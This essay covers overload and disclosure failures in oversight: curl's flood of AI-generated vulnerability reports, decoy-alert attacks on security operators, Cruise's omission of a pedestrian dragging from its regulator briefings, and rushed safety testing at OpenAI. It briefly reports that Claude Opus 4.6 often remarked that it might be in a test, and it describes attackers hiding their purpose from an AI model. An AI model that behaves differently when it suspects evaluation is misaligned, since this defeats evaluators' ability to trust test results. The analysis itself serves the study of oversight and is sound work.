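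In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the project was "effectively being DDoSed", in a statement reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2025). A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, uses many machines to flood a server until it can't respond. The reports had a similar effect on the team, but the senders didn't seem to want to stop it from reviewing them. Most wanted a reward, and Stenberg thought that many believed they were helping. The overload therefore came mainly from incentives. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

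Bounties can't fully explain the increase, though. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures for other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Those projects' report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly in the year that curl's rose sharply. Stenberg could not say why curl fared worse.

### How a backlog grows

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a modest rise in reports can overwhelm a team that had been coping. Its simplest standard result is:

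W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of reports that arrive each week, μ is the average number the team can handle in a week, and W is the mean time in weeks from a report's arrival to the team's decision.

The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reports are quick and a few take very long. Under that distribution, a report the team has already started still needs as much more time, on average, as a new one. The formula also requires λ to be smaller than μ.

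Suppose a new report has L others ahead of it on average, including the one in progress. Each report, including the new one, takes 1/μ weeks, so the average stay is W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate times the average stay, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives μW = λW + 1, and therefore W = 1/(μ − λ).

For a team that can handle five reports a week, the formula gives these values:

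| Reports arriving per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks | 9 |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks | 49 |
| 5 or more | No stable value | Grows without limit |

Reports wait even when the team has spare capacity overall, because the team can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. The closer arrivals come to capacity, the fewer idle hours remain for clearing the backlog. A small reduction in reports can therefore shorten delays a great deal when the team is near capacity. At 4.9 reports a week, a filter that removed 8% of them would cut the mean time from ten weeks to two. At four a week, the same filter would save less than two days.

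curl doesn't fit the assumptions exactly. Reports that arrive in bursts, like the seven in January, cause longer waits than the formula predicts for the same weekly average. On the other hand, people can raise μ for a while by working longer hours, as Stenberg did. The formula also measures only delay, and says nothing about the mistakes of a tired reviewer.

### Decoy alerts that hide real ones

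An adversary could create the same kind of flood on purpose. Ditz and colleagues' list of threats to oversight largely leaves this out, but Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu (2021) model it in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. In their model, a security operator watches alerts from a computer network, and the attacker hides real attacks among many feints, which are fake attacks meant only to set off alerts.

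Huang and Zhu model the attacks as a semi-Markov process, a random sequence in which the next event depends only on the current one and the time between events can vary. The operator can see each alert's category label but has to inspect the alert to learn whether the attack behind it is real. New alerts distract from that inspection. As a defence, they propose a program that highlights selected alerts at intervals and plays down the others, so that the operator can concentrate on one for longer. In their numerical results, risk is lowest at a moderate level of deliberate inattention.

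A simplified example with invented numbers shows how ignoring alerts can help. Suppose an alert arrives every ten minutes, an inspection takes 25 minutes, and the operator always switches to the newest alert. The operator never finishes an inspection and catches nothing. If a program hides two out of every three alerts, the operator has 30 minutes for each of the rest and catches a third of the real attacks. If it hides five out of six, the operator has an hour for each, more than an inspection needs, but catches only a sixth of the attacks.

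In Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer, removing requests at random always made things worse, but in this example it helps because an unfinished inspection catches nothing. Which result applies to a real workplace depends on whether its reviewers suffer more from the number of items or from the interruptions.

Huang and Zhu's simulation can't settle that, because its simulated operator is based on assumptions about attention. Real operators might learn to recognise feints, ignore distractions without help, or refuse to trust a program that hides warnings from them. Only experiments with working staff could show how far these effects change the best setting. An attacker might also learn which alerts the program plays down and time the real attack to match, so the program's choice of alerts should be hard to predict.

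### What curl tried

In May 2025 the project took its first measures, requiring everyone who submitted a report to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood the problem. The team also began to ban anyone who sent slop, immediately and without warning. But senders could lie about using AI, and those who were banned could return under another name. Two months later Stenberg reported more slop than ever and called bans a rather toothless threat.

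Stenberg also ridiculed the worst reports in public, to teach people never to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce. In January 2026 one sender told him that the ridicule had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, because he knew the sender only by an alias, but he conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. The reports kept coming. Public criticism can deter only people who have heard of it, and a newcomer who asks a chatbot for a quick way to earn money probably hasn't.

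The project ended the reward and moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for hosting code, at the same time. The inflow of reports fell at first, and Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that it had "dried out substantially", but he could not tell which change was responsible. GitHub suited the team poorly, partly because they couldn't publish rejected reports there or label them as slop. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without a reward.

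The number of reports then rose higher than ever, but the slop did not come back. Removing the reward may have kept away people who were only after money. Stenberg credits better AI tools for the better reports. When a reader asked what the project had changed, he replied, writing as bagder (2026), that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed".

### Valid reports become the burden

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16% by April 2026. A larger share of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. He had asked on social media, so their answers don't show how common the trend was.

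Better reports meant more work for the team. *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026 gives an average of one report every 20 hours, or about 8.4 a week. With 15 to 16% confirmed, that is about 1.3 real vulnerabilities a week, compared with one every ten weeks in the first half of 2025. The team can close a worthless report after refuting it, but for a real one it must write a patch, investigate when the flaw first appeared, publish an advisory and discuss the flaw with the person who found it.

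*Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 records that 18 reports arrived within 24 hours that month, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier. Later in May, Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He observed that the backlog would grow unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived, which is the condition in the queueing formula.

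The reports also made curl safer. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). None was above medium severity, so the team was exhausting itself on flaws that were real but mostly minor.

In response, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he doubted it.

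When the intake reopened on 3 August, the maintainers expected a month's worth of stored-up reports. According to *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026, only seven came in the first week, and the team confirmed one of them. Some senders may have lost interest or found other projects to examine, and the team would not know if any of them had found a real flaw.

The relief did not last. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. In early November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all low in severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability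 it described. So 41 of the 45 described a real problem, but the scanner had greatly overstated how many mattered for security.

By then the project had changed its process again. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and to keep only more serious ones private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws and that each report takes as much work as before. He hopes that more people will share the work, which would raise μ in the queueing formula. The earlier remedies were meant to lower λ.

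The team has also begun to classify more far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs. That saves the work of an advisory, but it lowers the share of confirmed vulnerabilities, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

### What filters turn away

In May 2025, when Stenberg introduced the question about AI, he had not seen any valid security reports made with AI help. A complete ban on AI-assisted reports would have seemed to exclude nothing useful. Five months later, his team finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in curl. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real and led to fixes, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. By late 2026, every report the project received involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have shut out everyone who admitted using it.

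How much harm a filter does therefore depends on what people are sending at the time. A filter that turned away most bad reports but also, by mistake, one real vulnerability in ten would have made curl miss about one real vulnerability every two years at the rates of early 2025, and about one every eight weeks at the rates of April 2026. A project that installs a filter during a flood of junk needs to check later whether the filter still makes sense.

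Some filters also affect certain reporters more than others. Stenberg rejected charging a fee for each report, partly because international payments and refunds would create work, and partly because the fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Requiring a good reputation score would similarly exclude first-time reporters.

Stenberg had feared that ending the reward could drive away skilled researchers. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending it was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. This shows that curl could get plenty of valid reports without paying for them, but it doesn't prove that rewards are unnecessary, because the tools improved so much in the meantime.

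Closing the intake is the least selective filter, because it turns away serious reports along with trivial ones. On 15 September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived in early July from someone without a support contract, it would have waited about a month.

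A filter can also test the claim instead of the sender. When someone proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automated checks run first, and no maintainer needs to look at the change until it passes. Stenberg says AI has caused the project no comparable trouble with these proposals. The nearest equivalent for a security report is a demonstration that triggers the flaw. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but a model can now often do it after a prompt or two. Asking for a demonstration would therefore add little work for honest reporters, and it would spare reviewers much of the work of checking whether the flaw exists. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the flaw matters, because many of the newer reports rely on combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose.

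## What Cruise did not tell regulators about a robotaxi crash

curl's reviewers received more reports than they could examine. The officials who supervised Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had time to examine its account of a crash, but the account left out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise briefed federal, state and city officials the next day, and several of them came away without knowing about the dragging.

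The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with an analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview any regulators, so their account of Cruise's meetings with them relies mainly on evidence from Cruise.

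### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid her. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

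The Cruise car struck the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Just before the impact, the sensors that help the software locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map concealed this. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again and dragged her underneath it, reaching 7.7 mph. It made its final stop only when it detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

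Cruise was largely not to blame for the first part of the crash, but the second part revealed a defect that its other cars shared. The company recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles in November to fix it. Anyone deciding in early October whether those cars should stay on the road needed to know about the second part.

### What Cruise knew, and when

Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, so Cruise's leaders focused on correcting them. Shortly after midnight the communications team drafted a line telling reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team didn't yet know that the robotaxi had moved again.

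At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a 77-member chat channel that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped underneath. He had worked this out from technical data. The movement came up at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. The full video, 45 seconds long and taken from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14, but no one was notified until 6:28.

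Cruise kept giving reporters its original account well into the afternoon. Leaders had considered correcting the public statement but decided that an edit would hurt their credibility. The car had stopped after the impact, as the statement said, but most readers would have understood that it stayed there.

### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and wait for questions. Staff described this as letting the video speak for itself, and nobody planned to raise the dragging first. Besides city officials, Cruise had to deal with three regulators: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally; the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses their passenger services.

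| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video twice, with connection problems | They did not ask for a copy |
| NHTSA | The video cut out or stopped before the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | Most Cruise participants say they played the full video; the DMV says it ended at the car's first stop | 13 October |
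| CPUC | A phone call; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the full video several times without interruption | They saw it at the meeting |

As the team prepared for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and colleagues drafted an answer in case officials asked about it. But the engineer who showed the video had a poor internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed. During the questions, he or an official remarked that the last thing you would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but an official could have inferred from it that the car had not moved. A Cruise lawyer told a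 colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the file that afternoon.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the DMV saw. One Cruise participant also remembered the company not showing the full video, and an examination of the engineer's computer did not resolve the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably did play the full video, but that connection problems may well have hidden the ending. Some officials may also have looked away in shock when the Nissan hit the woman. Other employees later told the lawyers that someone from the meeting had been relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

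On 10 October the DMV asked for a longer recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a recording from six, without the low front views that captured the impact and the second movement most clearly. When officials objected, Cruise uploaded the original 45-second video the same day.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) received only a phone call on 3 October. In a sworn declaration to the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took the call stated that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer her a video. He told the lawyers that he offered one and she declined, and messages between Cruise employees later that month give his account some support. By both accounts, he did not mention the dragging.

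The city's transport, police and fire officials met Cruise that afternoon. Staff again left the dragging out of their introduction, but this time the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved. The engineer replayed the video up to half a dozen times, and Cruise confirmed what it showed. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and both noticed the car move again.

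Comparing the meetings suggests that a working video could have informed the other agencies, but might not have been enough. A Cruise vice president said the mayor's transport adviser had noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging. Viewers also have to work out for themselves which seconds of a video matter, and an official who expects to learn how a collision happened has little reason to study what the car did afterwards.

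### The written reports

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. On the form, the agency asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A Cruise paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the report. The people who had to approve it included the deputy general counsel who had called the movement the biggest issue that morning. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

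For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the woman. One replied that there was none, referring only to the woman's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported no updates. No lawyer checked the filing. Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* gives 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

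By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Three financial penalties followed:

- **CPUC, $112,500.** The California Public Utilities Commission questioned Cruise's initial offer of $75,000 and suggested $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it lacked the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay that amount. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024, according to Chiem (2024), in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*.
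- **NHTSA, $1.5 million.** The agency signed the consent order on 26 September 2024 and announced it on 30 September, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported. The order also required extra safety reporting for at least two years.
- **Justice Department, $500,000.** Cruise agreed to this criminal fine on 14 November 2024, according to Shepardson (2024), in *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*. Under the three-year agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

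### Concealment or poor judgment

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, a hostile attitude to regulators and a mistaken belief that playing a video fulfilled the duty to explain. Attendance varied from meeting to meeting, and some of those who attended did not know about the dragging. The lawyers also found it implausible that Cruise would send the video to NHTSA and show it to the city while trying to hide it from the DMV.

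That argument makes it less likely that Cruise planned to keep the dragging secret from every agency, but it doesn't explain why employees said nothing after the meetings. Some knew by midday that the video had failed, and an email or phone call would have corrected the problem. Cruise partly corrected it by sending NHTSA the file, but the DMV waited ten days for its copy. An employee who hopes nobody will ask isn't acting in good faith, even without planning to conceal anything.

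Cruise later admitted more than its lawyers' investigation had found. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. The charge concerned only the written report, while the lawyers' conclusion covered all of Cruise's dealings with regulators. Because the admission was part of a negotiated settlement, no court heard evidence about who had intended what, and the public record does not resolve the difference between the two accounts on intent.

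The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's honesty rule by omitting essential facts, even if it didn't mean to mislead. A regulator with such a rule can act on an omission without proving why the company left the facts out.

Cruise's treatment of the press was more clearly a case of deliberately withholding context. Its leaders knew about the dragging, discussed whether to disclose it and chose not to, because they feared more bad coverage and believed they owed reporters less than they owed regulators. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to respond, and the magazine published a local politician's account the next day. Cruise gave its own public account in a blog post on 24 October, the day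 the DMV suspended its permits.

### Why silence should give a company away

Cruise's staff expected officials to ask about anything they needed to know. Economic theory offers a stronger reason to expect disclosure. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so voluntarily, because buyers will think badly of any seller who stays silent.

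Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and a regulator can verify any score a company discloses. At first the regulator assumes that silent companies have the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by disclosing its score. The companies still silent average 25, so the regulator lowers its estimate for them to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then disclose too, and the estimate falls to 12.5. After four more rounds it is below 1.

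More generally, if the regulator assumes that a silent company scores s, every company scoring above s discloses, and those that stay silent average s/2. The regulator's assumption is correct only if s = s/2, so s must be 0. Economists call this process unravelling. It suggests that a regulator need not force companies to disclose, provided that disclosure is free, nobody can fake a score, and the regulator knows that companies have the information and draws the right conclusion from silence.

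### When the regulator doesn't know what exists

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if a company might have nothing to disclose. Suppose a company knows its score with probability p, and a company that doesn't know its score can't prove that. An informed company with a bad score can then stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

Let t be the score below which informed companies stay silent. The silent group contains uninformed companies, which average 50 and have weight 1 − p, and informed companies below t, which average t/2 and have weight p × t/100. A company with a score of exactly t gains nothing by speaking or staying silent, so the average of the whole silent group must equal t. Solving for t gives:

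t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that a company knows its score (p) | Informed companies stay silent below (t) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |

Even when 99% of companies know their scores, about 9% of those that know will say nothing. The regulator interprets silence correctly on average, but it can't tell a company with a bad result from one with no result.

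Cruise's regulators were in a worse position than the regulator in Dye's model, who knows which score is missing. They had an account that seemed to end when the car stopped, and nothing in it indicated that there was more to ask about, so Cruise's silence gave them no reason for suspicion. NHTSA's form asked for post-crash details, but in a free-text description, where an omission leaves no visible gap. Separate questions, such as whether the vehicle moved after first stopping and how far, would have forced Cruise to answer truthfully, leave a blank or write something false.

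### When disclosure has a cost

Unravelling also stops if disclosure itself harms the company. Suppose revealing a score is as bad for a company as losing c points, whatever the score is. A company will then disclose only if its score minus c is higher than the score the regulator infers from silence. If companies below t stay silent, the regulator infers t/2, so at the threshold t − c = t/2, and t = 2c. If c is 10, every company below 20 stays silent, including some that score well above the 10 the regulator infers.

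Such costs include legal review and the exposure of trade secrets. They don't include embarrassment over a bad result, which comes from the bad news itself and is already part of the low score in the model. Cruise's fear of another news cycle was mostly fear of that embarrassment. Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging in one sentence, so cost in the economists' sense explains little of this case.

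### When listeners are too trusting

The theory also assumes that listeners are suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could only report the true number or say nothing. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones.

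If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assume, only a sender with a 1 could stay silent, and receivers would always read silence as 1. In the experiment, senders usually reported high numbers but often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The senders predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond, so their silence was a sensible reaction to trusting receivers and not simply a mistake.

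Senders can keep gaining from silence if receivers are too trusting. Suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and the rest report their numbers. The silent senders' true average is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, both kinds of silent sender do better than they would by reporting, so they stay silent. If receivers guess 1.5, a sender with a 2 would rather report it, and unravelling resumes.

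The experiment also suggests that feedback could help, since receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. Regulators seldom get such feedback, because a fact that a company successfully withholds usually stays unknown. They also deal with the same few companies for years and come to rely on them. After a tense meeting with the DMV in mid-October, a Cruise vice president told colleagues that officials relied on the company a lot more than Cruise had expected.

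Regulators might do better than laboratory participants, who play for small sums and have no professional duty to be suspicious. But evidence from a real market is similar. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios examined American salad dressings before and after fat labelling became compulsory. Low-fat brands had labelled themselves voluntarily, while most of the fattiest had not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after the change, which suggests that many shoppers had not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

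### Outside evaluators of AI models

People who test AI models from outside the company depend on the developer much as NHTSA depended on Cruise. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them study its internal workings. They may also get documents, such as a description of the training or the results of the developer's own tests. Without those documents, evaluators won't know which faults the developer has already found, though they may discover some themselves.

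METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. Such a list helps with Dye's problem, because evaluators can see when a company refuses a question or answers it vaguely. But METR could not verify much of what OpenAI told it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers at least knew that the company had reviewed the report.

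Evaluators can also state what they could not establish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes how the company tested the model. It reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions and found that the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore judged that it could learn little about whether the model was aligned without substantial further experiments.

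Many developers of AI agents publish much less. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed public information about 30 agents and found no results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. A reader can't tell whether those developers ran no tests, ran some and found no problems, or found a problem. If unravelling worked in this market, developers with good results would have published them to stand apart from the rest. Some may stay silent because test results can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Others may have noticed that customers don't think worse of developers who publish nothing.

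AI models can lack context in the same way when judging a request. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers gave Anthropic's model tasks without revealing their real purpose.

An evaluator can reduce its dependence on the developer by asking for a dated list of every safety test the developer has run on a model, including abandoned tests. The evaluator then knows which results to ask for and can report any that the developer refuses to provide. A developer could still leave a test off the list, but the list would then be a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. The AI Office's power to fine companies for misleading answers depends on the same distinction. Some European liability rules go further and let a court presume a defect when a company withholds evidence.

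## Deadlines for safety testing at OpenAI

Even a reviewer who has all the relevant facts needs time to examine them. Before an AI developer releases a new model, staff and outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Managers use the results to decide whether to release it. If they have already set a release date, the testers must finish by then, however much remains unclear.

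The press reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI gave testers too little time. In 2026 the company paused training more than once and dropped a planned release.

### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, its first major model since adopting its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. That July the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week. Maine's Sun Journal carried the full report.

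Three people whom the Post did not name said that some members of the safety team felt pressured that week to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. One of the three said that OpenAI had "basically failed at the process".

Another unnamed source, a representative of the preparedness team, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

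OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The named critics spoke more generally. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described safety work rushed to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before these tests took place.

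The single week also covers only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on various versions from early March, about two months before the launch, to late June, about six weeks after it. Their findings after the launch could still affect the features OpenAI had held back, such as some of the multimedia ones, but not the decision to launch in May.

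The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it had a fallback plan. In April the preparedness representative had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The testers could reject the new version without cancelling the launch, which made it much easier for them to report bad news. But the plan would have helped only if a week was long enough for the tests to reveal a problem and for the advisers to recognise it.

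### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times had shrunk further. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for evaluations, and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An unnamed current tester called this reckless.

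The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact, because OpenAI also spent those six months making the model safer. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, a team with a few days would probably have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which would later evaluate GPT-5, soon lent the unnamed testers some support. It wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that with more effort it might have got the model to perform better. Its tests for dangerous abilities may therefore have underestimated what o3 could do.

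Developers can also shorten testing by testing for fewer risks. Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

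### Was the urgency manufactured?

Asking who set the date and what happens if it is missed would have tested the clerk's five o'clock deadline, and the same questions apply to a model launch.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o, and no law, contract or emergency is known to have required a launch in mid-May. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so a later launch might have received less attention. The fallback plan also shows that the leaders could imagine launching without the final version. The testers therefore seem to have been short of time because managers preferred a particular day.

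In OpenAI's defense, it sets release dates under real constraints. It competes with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, and needs customers and investors to pay for its research. If it falls far behind, a less careful company may take its place. Delay also makes users wait for a more useful product. A tester who considers only the risks of release will always want more time, so somebody has to decide when testing ends.

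Competition gives a company a reason to release models soon, but seldom in a particular week. For a single launch such as GPT-4o, one more week of testing would have been a small loss in a competition that lasts years, so the urgency looks manufactured. The general move from months of testing to days is harder to classify. A company that added several months to every release would fall behind rivals that did not, and it can't remove that pressure alone. The pressure still comes from choices, but those of several companies responding to one another. An agreement or law that set a minimum testing period for all of them could relieve it.

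Deadlines can weaken safety testing without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI's testers knew who had set their deadline, but apparently lacked the authority to move it. Nobody deceived them about the date, whereas invented users pressed the lone maintainer of the software project XZ Utils to hand over some of his control.

### How speed costs accuracy

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe how people trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a reviewer must choose between two answers, safe and unsafe, and keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero and moves toward the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of strength s pushes it up and down. The reviewer decides when the total reaches a threshold. At +a the decision is right, and at −a it is wrong. A larger a means that the reviewer demands more evidence. The standard results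 are:

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows.

The second result follows from the first. If p is the error rate, the total ends at −a in a fraction p of cases and at +a in the rest, so its average final value is a(1 − 2p). Since the total moves at an average rate of v, the average time to reach an endpoint is a(1 − 2p)/v. Substituting the formula for p turns 1 − 2p into tanh(va/s²).

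With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these values:

| Evidence demanded (a) | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |

Halving the decision threshold a from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time by about 70% and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. A manager who looks only at the schedule will see a large time saving. The extra errors may go unnoticed for months, or forever if nobody runs into them.

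In the model's terms, OpenAI's argument about automation is that better tests raise the drift, because each day of testing yields more information. To decide in 0.23 units of time and still be wrong only 12% of the time, the reviewer would need a drift of about 1.8 instead of 1. Faster testing can be just as accurate, but only if the tests have improved enough, and the number of days doesn't show whether they have.

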